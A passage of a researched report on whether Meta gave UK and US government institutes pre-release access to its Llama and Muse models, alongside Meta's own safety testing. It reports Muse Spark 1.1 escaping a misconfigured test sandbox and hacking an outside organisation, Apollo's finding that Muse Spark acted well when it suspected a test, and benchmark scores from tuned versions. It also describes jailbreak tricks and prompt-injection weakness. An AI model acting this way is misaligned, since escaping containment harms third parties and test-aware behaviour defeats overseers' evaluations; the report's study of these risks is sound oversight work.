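The lawmakers seem to have anticipated this problem. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can first use a model, so that calling a release a preview would not postpone the company's duties. They also asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each model, and to give the exact dates.

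If Meta were to say that the UK institute had tested a Llama model, the statement would mean little without the date of the test, since anyone can test an open-weight model once it is public. Testing after release is also a bigger problem with Llama than with a closed model, because Meta can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Google's record also shows why outsiders can infer little from one test about whether the next model was shared early. The company gave the institute early access to Gemini Ultra but shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. According to the January 2026 parliamentary question, it then gave early access again for Gemini 3. Meta could similarly have withheld Llama 3 and shared Llama 3.1, or the other way round.

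### Anthropic and Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before launching it on 1 September. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations did get access and that Anthropic had not publicly explained the decision. TNW had not independently verified the report. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, and described British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI.

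This resembles the arrangement Clegg described in 2024, in which an American company deals chiefly with American testers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the report "just the start of what is to come". He argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relied on the institute for more than two more years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that the British institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart.

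According to TNW, the Financial Times described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Earlier cases seem to contradict that. Google said it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after release, and the Center for AI Safety newsletter reported that Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024 without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times may have been using a narrow definition of a major model, or counting only from when regular testing began. Either way, its description is not good evidence that Meta had submitted Llama 3.1 or Llama 4.

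The government was more willing to talk about testing this time than it had been eight months earlier, when Narayan refused to say which models the institute could get. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The government therefore does sometimes confirm a test, particularly when doing so makes the institute look well connected. Its silence about Llama is only weak evidence that Meta did not give access, because the institute has tested many models that ministers have never mentioned.

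People noticed the missing test because Anthropic had an established record with the institute. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. It changed its defences in response to their findings. The institute had also tested Mythos 5, the model's immediate predecessor, even though a US government review had restricted that model to selected American organisations. Meta has no comparable public record with the institute, so a missed test of a new Llama would be much harder to spot.

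The two companies also gave different numbers of people access to an untested model. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic made Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model, generally available, but Ticong notes that it blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos allows for vetted researchers. Anthropic could still give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before letting more people use it. Meta could not do this with a Llama model once it had published the weights.

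## The United States testing agreements, from Meta's absence in 2024 to the request of 2026

In April 2024 Nick Clegg described the US institute as Meta's main government contact. The institute announced its first two testing agreements that August, neither with Meta. In June 2026 a Meta spokesman said that the company hoped to sign one soon. Six web searches on 4 December 2026 found no announcement that it had signed one.

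### The memoranda of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of what two sides intend to do that doesn't legally bind them. NIST announced on 29 August that the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. In return, the institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements.

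The announced terms were loose. NIST did not define a "major" model, set a minimum number of days for testing or specify whether the companies would switch off their safeguards. A company could have met the terms by giving the institute access to an ordinary chat interface a few days before launch. The arrangement could still lead to a serious examination, as the joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn shows.

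The memoranda were loose, but they went further than anything Meta had promised. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* said they "go deeper" than the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had by then made to the Biden administration, because they let the government review the models. The 2023 commitments had not required testing by the government.

The memoranda also had some political value for the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, contrasted them with SB-1047, a California safety bill with penalties for violations, which the state legislature passed the same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill. A company that wanted to avoid compulsory rules had an interest in showing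 that voluntary testing worked. Meta shared that interest, since it, OpenAI and Google had all written to California's lawmakers with concerns about the bill.

A US testing agreement with Meta would probably have helped the UK institute as well. The UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and passed the results to the US institute under an arrangement between the two governments, according to FedScoop. The US institute could presumably share its results in the same way. For a company that disliked repeating tests in every country, a single American test with findings shared with the UK looks close to ideal.

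### The companies that did not sign

Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were also missing from the August 2024 announcement of testing agreements. Meta's absence stood out only after those three signed their own agreements in May 2026.

NIST did not explain why any company was absent, and neither FedScoop nor Jackson reported an explanation from Meta. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said only that the two agreements were "just the start". Her remark suggests that the institute wanted more agreements, but it does not show that the institute had already asked Meta for one.

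Timing is a more plausible explanation for Meta's absence than its practice of publishing weights or a general dislike of AI regulation. Meta had released Llama 3.1 on 23 July, five weeks before the August agreements, and its next major release, Llama 4, was more than seven months away, so it may have had no finished model to hand over. But that wouldn't explain why Meta still had no agreement when Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Publishing weights can't be the whole reason, because Google and Microsoft, which mainly sell access to hosted models, hadn't signed either. Nor can a general dislike of AI regulation, because OpenAI had also objected to the California bill and signed anyway.

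Jackson lists Meta as a member of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a wider group that supported the institute's work, along with OpenAI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Membership was not a testing agreement, and it evidently did not give the government access to unreleased models. OpenAI needed a separate memorandum to arrange that access, and Google and Microsoft signed their own agreements in 2026. Meta could therefore truthfully say that it worked with the US institute without ever having shown it a model before release.

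### What the 2026 agreements added

The change of president put the testing programme's survival in doubt. The institute changed significantly at the start of Donald Trump's term, and observers expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. When Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, he complained of regulation "used under the guise of national security".

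CAISI nevertheless kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead role in national security assessments. CAISI also evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and published the results.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement did:

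- CAISI can evaluate models before the public gets them, and can go on assessing them afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- The agreements support testing in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies.
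- CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing.

In a classified environment, American testers should be able to ask models directly about the weapons that worry them, whereas the British were limited to questions about harmless viruses.

Versions with reduced safeguards would be especially useful for testing a Meta model before people could download it. NIST wrote that developers frequently supply such versions, which is weaker than a requirement to supply them.

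NIST also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include assessments after release and other research as well as pre-release tests, but NIST did not break it down or name the models. It could include an evaluation of a publicly available Llama model that CAISI had downloaded.

The announcement did not make clear which companies had earlier partnerships. It said the agreements built on "previously announced partnerships" that CAISI had renegotiated, and Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* took this to mean partnerships with the three companies in its headline. The phrase more likely referred to OpenAI and Anthropic, since a spokesperson told Axios that the earlier partnerships with those two companies were continuing under updated memoranda. Either way,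 five companies now had agreements.

Tom's Hardware called these five "every major U.S. frontier AI lab", which left out Meta. There was some basis for this, since Meta had released Muse Spark, the first model in its new family, only a month earlier, and the model was not quite as powerful as other companies' leading models. By late June, the New York Times counted Meta as a major developer and reported that it was the only one holding out. Neither account suggests that Meta had signed.

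A company might have hesitated to give CAISI its unreleased models, because it could reasonably wonder who would be holding them in a year's time. CAISI had no permanent legal standing, and bills to give it that standing had not passed. The administration had forced out CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

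None of this stopped Anthropic from renegotiating its agreement, though it had far more to complain about. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk in March, after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits over the dispute were still open during the renegotiation. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK institute at about the same time as its American one, according to Fox Business. That weakens the case that dealing with two governments is too much trouble for a large American company.

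### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The day before CAISI announced the new agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, had prompted the idea.

The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It set up a framework for the federal government to evaluate new models and gave officials until the end of July to design the process, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. Participation was voluntary, and the aim was for companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before making it public.

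Thirty days contains about 21 working days, close to the longest period that outside testers had previously had. But as Engadget describes the order, the period is "up to" 30 days, so a company could also comply by giving the government only a weekend.

The government soon showed that it would also act after a release. In mid-June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, citing national security. To make sure it complied, Anthropic suspended access for everyone, which it could do because both models were hosted. Meta could not have carried out such an order for a model whose weights it had already published.

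### The request to Meta and its reply

On 23 June 2026 the New York Times reported that federal officials were pressing Meta to submit its models for evaluation. According to Engadget's summary of the report, the officials had emailed Meta, asking to assess the models' capabilities and identify vulnerabilities. Meta was the only major AI company that had not volunteered its models for review. The others had reportedly been sharing theirs for months, even though the review process under the June order did not exist yet.

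Francis Brennan, a Meta spokesman, said the company shared the administration's goal of "advancing US leadership on robust and secure frontier AI". He said Meta was working through the details and hoped to sign the agreement soon.

This is stronger evidence than any available about Meta and the UK institute, because a named spokesman confirmed that Meta had no signed agreement. That was three years after Meta's White House commitments and 22 months after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreements. His words also suggest that the two sides were discussing a particular text, though he did not explain which details were delaying it. In the part of his statement that Engadget quotes, he does not dispute the claim that Meta had not submitted its models.

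Meta could have shown CAISI a model informally, without an agreement, and a company that signs a memorandum can still leave out a particular release. Brennan confirmed that there was no agreement, but the claim that Meta had not volunteered any models rests on the New York Times report.

His statement is also only about what Meta hoped to do. It is not evidence that Meta later signed.

On 9 July, sixteen days after the report, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model without safeguards reached Meta's "high risk" threshold in two areas that CAISI also tests, chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable once safeguards were in place.

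Meta had also built a "helpful-only" version for its own tests, the kind of model that other developers often give CAISI. If the details Brennan mentioned were technical, building one was probably not among them. Meta gave "a small set of external users" access to Muse Spark 1.1 before the launch but did not identify them in its account of that decision. They could have included a government tester, although "users" in a "controlled deployment" sounds more like selected customers.

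### The breach during a private test, and a senator's letter

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into the computer systems of another organisation, which it did not name, during a test. This account comes from a letter that US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware sent to Mark Zuckerberg two days later. Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models, was running a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model tries to find and exploit weaknesses in a practice system. The test environment should have had no internet connection, but a "misconfiguration" by Irregular left one open. The model got out, found a security hole in the other organisation's systems and exploited it.

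OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches that summer, so signing a government agreement evidently didn't protect a company from this kind of failure. The incident also shows that Meta was willing to let outsiders test a model's hacking ability, so a refusal to allow such testing can't explain why it had no agreement with CAISI.

Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the breaches showed an urgent need for federal oversight. She called for federal testing standards, rules on containing models during tests and a duty to disclose incidents. Her letter asked 18 questions and requested written answers by 7 September. These were the ones closest to government testing:

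- whether Meta had told any federal agency about the breach, and if so which one, when and what it had said
- what checks Meta ran before deployment for behaviour such as copying its own weights or resisting shutdown, and what results it got for this model
- who at Meta could approve running a model with weaker refusals on cyber-attacks, and by what criteria
- how the version in the test differed from the one available to the public

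She did not ask whether Meta had signed an agreement with CAISI, or whether CAISI had tested Muse Spark 1.1. The omission is surprising because the New York Times had reported the government's request less than seven weeks earlier. Meta would have found a senator's request for a written answer harder to dodge than a reporter's question.

Her questions about weaker refusals also raise a difficulty for government testing, because a model without its usual safeguards is more dangerous if it escapes. If Meta gave CAISI such a model, CAISI would need better containment than Irregular had. The classified environments in the May agreements might provide it, but NIST did not describe how CAISI isolates the models it tests.

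### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Meta and five other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the other companies as Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026). The Associated Press reported the signing under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

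The accord covers a company's internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of its board. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

Unlike a government tester, an outside auditor normally checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. At Meta, an auditor might check whether staff ran the tests that the company's safety framework requires, whether the right executives saw the results and whether anyone overruled them. The auditor could do this by reading documents and interviewing people, without prompting the model.

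CAISI tests the model itself. Its staff can look for dangerous abilities that Meta's own tests missed, and can use classified knowledge that a private auditor usually lacks.

A CAISI test and an audit can each catch problems that the other would miss. A CAISI test might show that a model gives too much help with a biological weapon, but it would not reveal that managers had ignored an earlier warning about it. An auditor might report that Meta followed its procedures perfectly, even if the procedures were too weak. Meta's signature on the accord therefore doesn't make up for its lack of a testing agreement. As the press described it, the accord gave CAISI no access to Meta's models.

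The table sets out which of these documents each company is publicly known to have signed.

| Company | Memorandum with the US institute, August 2024 | Agreement with CAISI by May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, updated | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, updated | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Not on NDTV Profit's list |
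| Meta | No | No; "hope to sign" in June 2026 | Yes |

### Muse Glimmer, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

Meta released three more sets of models between August and October 2026. The six searches on 4 December found no sign that CAISI had seen any of them beforehand.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, on 10 August, five days after it disclosed the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on American open-source AI alongside it. According to the model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model does not count as "Frontier AI" under the company's safety framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's Preparedness Team assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated its risk as moderate or lower. The card names no government tester.

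CAISI might not have asked to test Muse Glimmer. Its agreements are about frontier models, and Meta's results put Muse Glimmer roughly level with other open models of its size on biology and chemistry questions. The lack of a known government test is therefore weak evidence that Meta was reluctant to allow one. Still, the model spread quickly. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, counted 136,783 downloads of one version alone in a single month.

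The case for a government test of Muse Wonder Full was much stronger. Meta released it on 12 October with a smaller sibling, Muse Wonder, and presented the pair as its most capable models yet at running agents. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports that Meta did not rule out that, without safeguards, Muse Wonder Full would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats. With safeguards, Meta rated the model "moderate or lower" in all three of its risk areas. These are Meta's own ratings, and on launch day outsiders had only the model card to check them against. Meta promised a full safety report later.

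Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It is about twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that it can run on two Apple desktop computers, so a user needs neither a data centre nor an account with a company that might notice misuse.

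Of the three releases, Muse Spark Open is the one for which a government test beforehand would have mattered most. Meta had been unable to rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards, and had relied partly on measures around the hosted model, including long-term monitoring of how people used it. Those measures do not carry over to downloaded weights. Muse Spark Open may differ from version 1.1 in ways that lower the risk. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open-weight models. The model also passed release criteria based on Meta's own safety framework. A government tester could have checked whether users could undo the extra training by fine-tuning the model.

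There was also enough time for testing. Meta had said on 10 August that it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open, which seems to be that release, came 66 days later, more than twice the 30 days in the June order. CAISI knew of the plan and had already been asking Meta for its models, so a lack of notice would be a poor excuse for either side.

Meta probably had no agreement with CAISI by early December, though this is not certain. CAISI had publicly announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the New York Times had reported on Meta's position, so both sides would have had good reason to announce an agreement if Meta had signed one. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence about whether CAISI had access to Meta's models.

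CAISI could have tested Muse Wonder Full or Muse Spark Open privately, since it has said that it evaluates unreleased models without naming them. If it did, the public cannot know what it found or whether Meta changed anything before release.

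## How Meta tested its models before release, and which outsiders took part

When no government tested a new Llama model, the evidence on it came from Meta's staff and from contractors and experts Meta chose. Meta published much more about this work in 2026 than it had in 2023. It names no government tester in its accounts of the weapons, hacking and red-team tests on Llama 3.1. The outside organisations it credits in its summary of the Muse Spark tests are private.

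### Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models

According to Meta's research paper on Llama 2, more than 350 people red-teamed the model, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Among them were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. In each round, testers attacked the model and Meta then trained it further on what they had found. Meta tracked how many times an hour an average tester could find a prompt that drew a harmful answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

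That is good evidence that the refusals became harder to talk round, but not that they would survive fine-tuning.

Meta left a 34-billion-parameter model out of the July 2023 release because it had not had enough time to red-team the model.

Meta's model card for the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, describes an "uplift" test, which measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. Outside experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons helped run the test, which compared using the model with using web search. The card doesn't name the experts or give any figures. Meta published much more detail about this kind of test three months later.

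### Whether Llama 3.1 helped people to hack

Meta published its security tests of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, the day it released the models. The main human study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise.

Each volunteer had an hour to break into a practice system using the internet but no language model. They then had another hour on a different system of similar difficulty, with help from the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining full control, and how long each phase took.

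| Group | Change in phases completed with Llama | Average time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| 31 novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s |
| 31 experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s |

Neither change in phases completed was statistically significant, because results varied so much from person to person that chance could explain both. No novice finished either challenge.

The order of the two sessions makes the result harder to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so they came to the second session with an hour's practice, which would make Llama look more useful than it was. Having half the volunteers start with the model would have dealt with this. Other problems would make Llama look less useful. Some sessions ran into people's scheduled meetings, and some volunteers let the model finish long answers so that the observers would have a complete record.

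Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. It is decent evidence that chatting with Llama 3.1 did not turn beginners into competent hackers, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Meta's main paper on the models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports only "insignificant uplift" and leaves out the 22%.

The researchers also had Llama attempt a simulated ransomware attack by itself. Over 85 runs, it was good at finding open network services, but its attempts to exploit weaknesses all failed. The researchers had not fine-tuned the model for the task or given it more elaborate agent software. They warned that skilled attackers who did so might get further, and anyone could try both because Meta was publishing the weights.

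The researchers used a "helpful-only" Llama to test phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into giving up information or installing malware. Human graders gave it 2.62 out of 5 for persuasion, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. There were only four graders, and the victims were also language models. In the version Meta's main paper describes, the 70-billion-parameter Llama served as the victim, the judge and one of the two attackers.

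Meta released the automated tests, so outsiders could repeat most of the work, but only once the weights were published. Repeating the study of 62 employees would require recruiting new volunteers.

### Whether it helped people to plan a chemical or biological attack

The weapons study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* had a stronger design in one respect, because it compared separate groups. Teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams could use only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3.1, which Meta had connected to web search, software for running calculations and a library of hundreds of scientific papers.

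Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan on criteria including accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts typically give their scores separately, see how the others scored and revise their own. Meta found no significant improvement among the teams with Llama, either overall or when it analysed the two model sizes separately and the chemical and biological scenarios separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

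Meta does not report the number of participants or the teams' scores, which a reader would need to judge that conclusion. It ran a preliminary study to make sure the sample was big enough, but does not state what size of effect the sample could detect. The separate analyses split the teams into smaller groups, so a finding of "no significant uplift" is weaker evidence there than it is for the whole sample. Meta also does not make clear whether it had switched off the model's refusals.

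The result is believable. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, found that every study comparing a language model with ordinary internet access had reported a non-significant increase in risk. It also noted that biological knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs. Meta was not alone in publishing too little. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without fully disclosing its methods or whether the result was statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues, by contrast, published their study's sample size of 45 people and named their outside partner, Gryphon Scientific.

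Meta designed its study with "a set of CBRNE experts", meaning specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It does not name them or their employers. Some may have worked for governments, but hiring such people is different from letting an institute run its own test and keep its own record of the results. Meta's description gives no sign that the study used the secret knowledge that the British government considered essential to such tests.

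### The red team and the benchmarks

Meta's permanent red team for Llama 3.1 included specialists in cybersecurity, attacks on machine-learning systems and harmful content, as well as people who knew particular languages and regions. Meta also brought in experts on child safety and worked with "internal and external" specialists on other serious risks.

Testers found that long conversations usually drew out more harmful answers than single questions. Adding the word "hypothetically" to a forbidden request or mixing several languages in one prompt could be enough to get a harmful answer. Meta used these findings to improve its training data and automated tests. It described the kinds of attack in some detail but did not publish how often each one still worked on the finished model.

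Meta also measured how often Llama gave a harmful answer and how often it refused a harmless request. It reported that Llama 3.1 compared well with three competitors. But the test questions were internal, and Meta acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers, which was its reason for not naming the competitors.

Many of the better safety results depended on Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens prompts and responses. It cut harmful answers by 65% on average. When it screened both prompts and responses in English, it also roughly doubled refusals of harmless requests. Meta published Llama Guard alongside Llama and encouraged developers to use it, but people running Llama on their own machines did not have to.

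### The Frontier AI Framework of February 2025

Until 2025, Meta had no published rule for how it would respond to a bad test result. It had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one, and Version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework is dated 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The framework starts from catastrophes that Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of high-impact biological weapons or widespread economic damage through scams. Meta then judges how much a model would help someone cause one.

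| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help towards a catastrophe | Release is possible |
| High | Give significant help | Limit access and hold back release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | "Uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent with safeguards | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

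At the critical level, Meta would also protect the model against theft, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", according to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* treated the policy as a notable step for a company known for giving its models away.

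Outsiders have a limited part in this process. According to a passage quoted by the technology site Wccftech, Meta brings in external experts "where required" to help work out how an attack might happen. IoT World Today reports that external experts join the risk assessment "where appropriate". Both phrases leave the decision to Meta. A government institute could qualify as an external expert, but Meta would have to invite it, and Meta could satisfy either phrase by consulting just one outside expert.

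The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, commended Meta for keeping its promise to publish a framework but criticised the contents. Its reviewers thought it strange that Meta considered only deliberate misuse, just as companies were starting to build agents that act by themselves. They also found the word "uniquely" unclear. If a rival's model could already help with an attack, Meta might argue that its own model did not uniquely enable that attack and so was not a critical risk.

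A fair assessment of an open-weight model rated high-risk would have to include an attempt to remove the safeguards that supposedly reduced its risk to moderate.

### Llama 4 under the new framework

Llama 4 came out two months after Meta published the framework. Its model card describes tests of whether the models could help with chemical and biological weapons or automate cyberattacks. Meta concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. The card gives no scores for these tests. It does not appear to rate the models on the framework's three levels or to name a government tester.

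Meta may well have rated them internally, since the card's language about catastrophic outcomes resembles the framework's. But Meta gave readers less detail than it had for Llama 3.1, even though it now had a formal policy to report against.

Meta's own results for Llama 4 were also harder to rely on because it had tuned particular versions to do well on well-known tests, published their scores and then released different versions. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as telling the Financial Times that the model's benchmark "results were fudged a little bit".

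Those benchmarks measured ability, not safety, and LeCun's remark is not evidence that Meta altered its weapons tests. It does show why it matters who does the testing, because an outside tester with access to the final weights could have checked whether the version in the report was the one people would download.

### Muse Spark and the longer reports of 2026

On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a longer one, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and released Muse Spark, a hosted model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the new version covers loss of control, where a model acts in ways people cannot easily stop. This partly answered the objection that Meta had considered only misuse. The standards apply to both open and closed models. Meta also promised "Safety & Preparedness Reports" with its test results, reasons for releasing a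 model and the limits of its testing.

Meta published its full report on Muse Spark after releasing the model. The Decoder noted at launch that the report was still to come, and Williams reported on 20 April that Meta had published the 158-page document the week before. Even so, Meta published far more about Muse Spark than it had about Llama 4.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would contribute substantially to an attack. The company had reached a much more reassuring conclusion about Llama 3.1 less than two years earlier.

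Meta then added safeguards and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in one biology test. Meta also set up systems to deter persistent misuse and to look for suspicious patterns in users' requests over time. It rated the risks of cyberattack and loss of control as moderate or lower from the start.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its director of alignment and risk were the main decision-makers on these ratings. They consulted the legal, policy and compliance teams. Wang also led the effort to build Meta's new models, so he had a strong interest in releasing Muse Spark, and he was one of the people judging whether it was safe to release. An outside tester could not have overruled him, but would have given him findings from someone without that interest.

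Some outsiders did take part. The report's summary includes these contributions:

| Outside tester or test | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether the model behaves as intended | The highest rate of "evaluation awareness" Apollo had seen |
| An external team of people | Jailbreaks | A handful worked, and Meta fixed most of them before launch |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page mislead a model | More easily misled than the other models Gray Swan evaluated |
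| FORTRESS, a benchmark made outside Meta | Resistance to harmful requests | Better than Google's model, worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's |

Most of these results are unflattering, and Meta deserves credit for publishing them. None of the four concerns the chemical and biological abilities that Meta had rated high risk. For those, the summary relies on Meta's own assessment.

### Apollo's finding

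Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people or pursue goals of their own, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch. The model often wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was an "alignment trap" and that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is a problem because a model that behaves well when it treats a scenario as a test may behave differently with real users.

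Meta investigated further and found that the model voiced suspicion in 19.8% of samples from publicly available tests, but in only 2% of samples from Meta's internal tests. Meta found evidence in three of the 20 evaluations it checked that suspicion had changed the model's behavior. None of the three measured dangerous abilities or affected the decision to release the model. They mostly used public material, which may have been in the model's training data.

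This is fairly reassuring about the weapons ratings, since the model almost never voiced suspicion during those tests, but less so about honesty and obedience. Apollo saw the behaviour in its own internal tests, so published questions are not an obvious explanation there. Counting voiced suspicion also misses any that the model doesn't express. Meta acknowledged a version of this problem, saying that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole set of tests look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

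Apollo's work shows that an outside test can add to a company's own testing, even when that testing is extensive. But Meta chose Apollo as the tester and published the finding in its own report.

Testers can reduce the problem by using questions that no model has seen. The US institute, now called CAISI, has worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. Scale is not independent of Meta, which invested $14.3 billion in it when it hired Wang, then Scale's chief executive.

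### Muse Spark Open

Meta tested Muse Spark on the assumption of "a user without access to model weights", which held only while the model was hosted. It therefore did not test what would happen if someone fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help highly skilled groups develop new biological weapons, until a later release made one necessary. Meta promised to publish further reports if it released the model in substantially different circumstances.

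Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the model was based on version 1.2, released in August, and so not on the version Apollo had tested. Meta said it had met the release thresholds in what it now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report.

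People could therefore download the weights before they could read the evidence that the model was safe to publish. At release, they had only Meta's statement that the model had passed its tests. The most important missing result is how much of the model's extra safety training survives fine-tuning. Meta may have tested this thoroughly, with or without outside help.

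## How governments tested Llama once its weights were public

A government institute could download the weights of Muse Spark Open, as any user can, and measure how much of its safety training survives fine-tuning without asking Meta for anything. The same is true of every published Llama. In late 2024, government bodies ran or supported three exercises that included a Llama model. As the organisers describe them, testers in all three asked the model questions and judged its answers, but did not retrain it to see what it would do without its refusals.

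| Exercise | Model | Before or after release | Meta's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise by the US, UK and Singapore institutes, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | About three months after | Apparently only the subject |
| Red-teaming event in Arlington, Virginia, October 2024 | Llama, version unknown | Almost certainly after | Probably took part |
| Singapore's red-teaming challenge, November–December 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | More than three months after | Took part |

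### Testing without the developer's help

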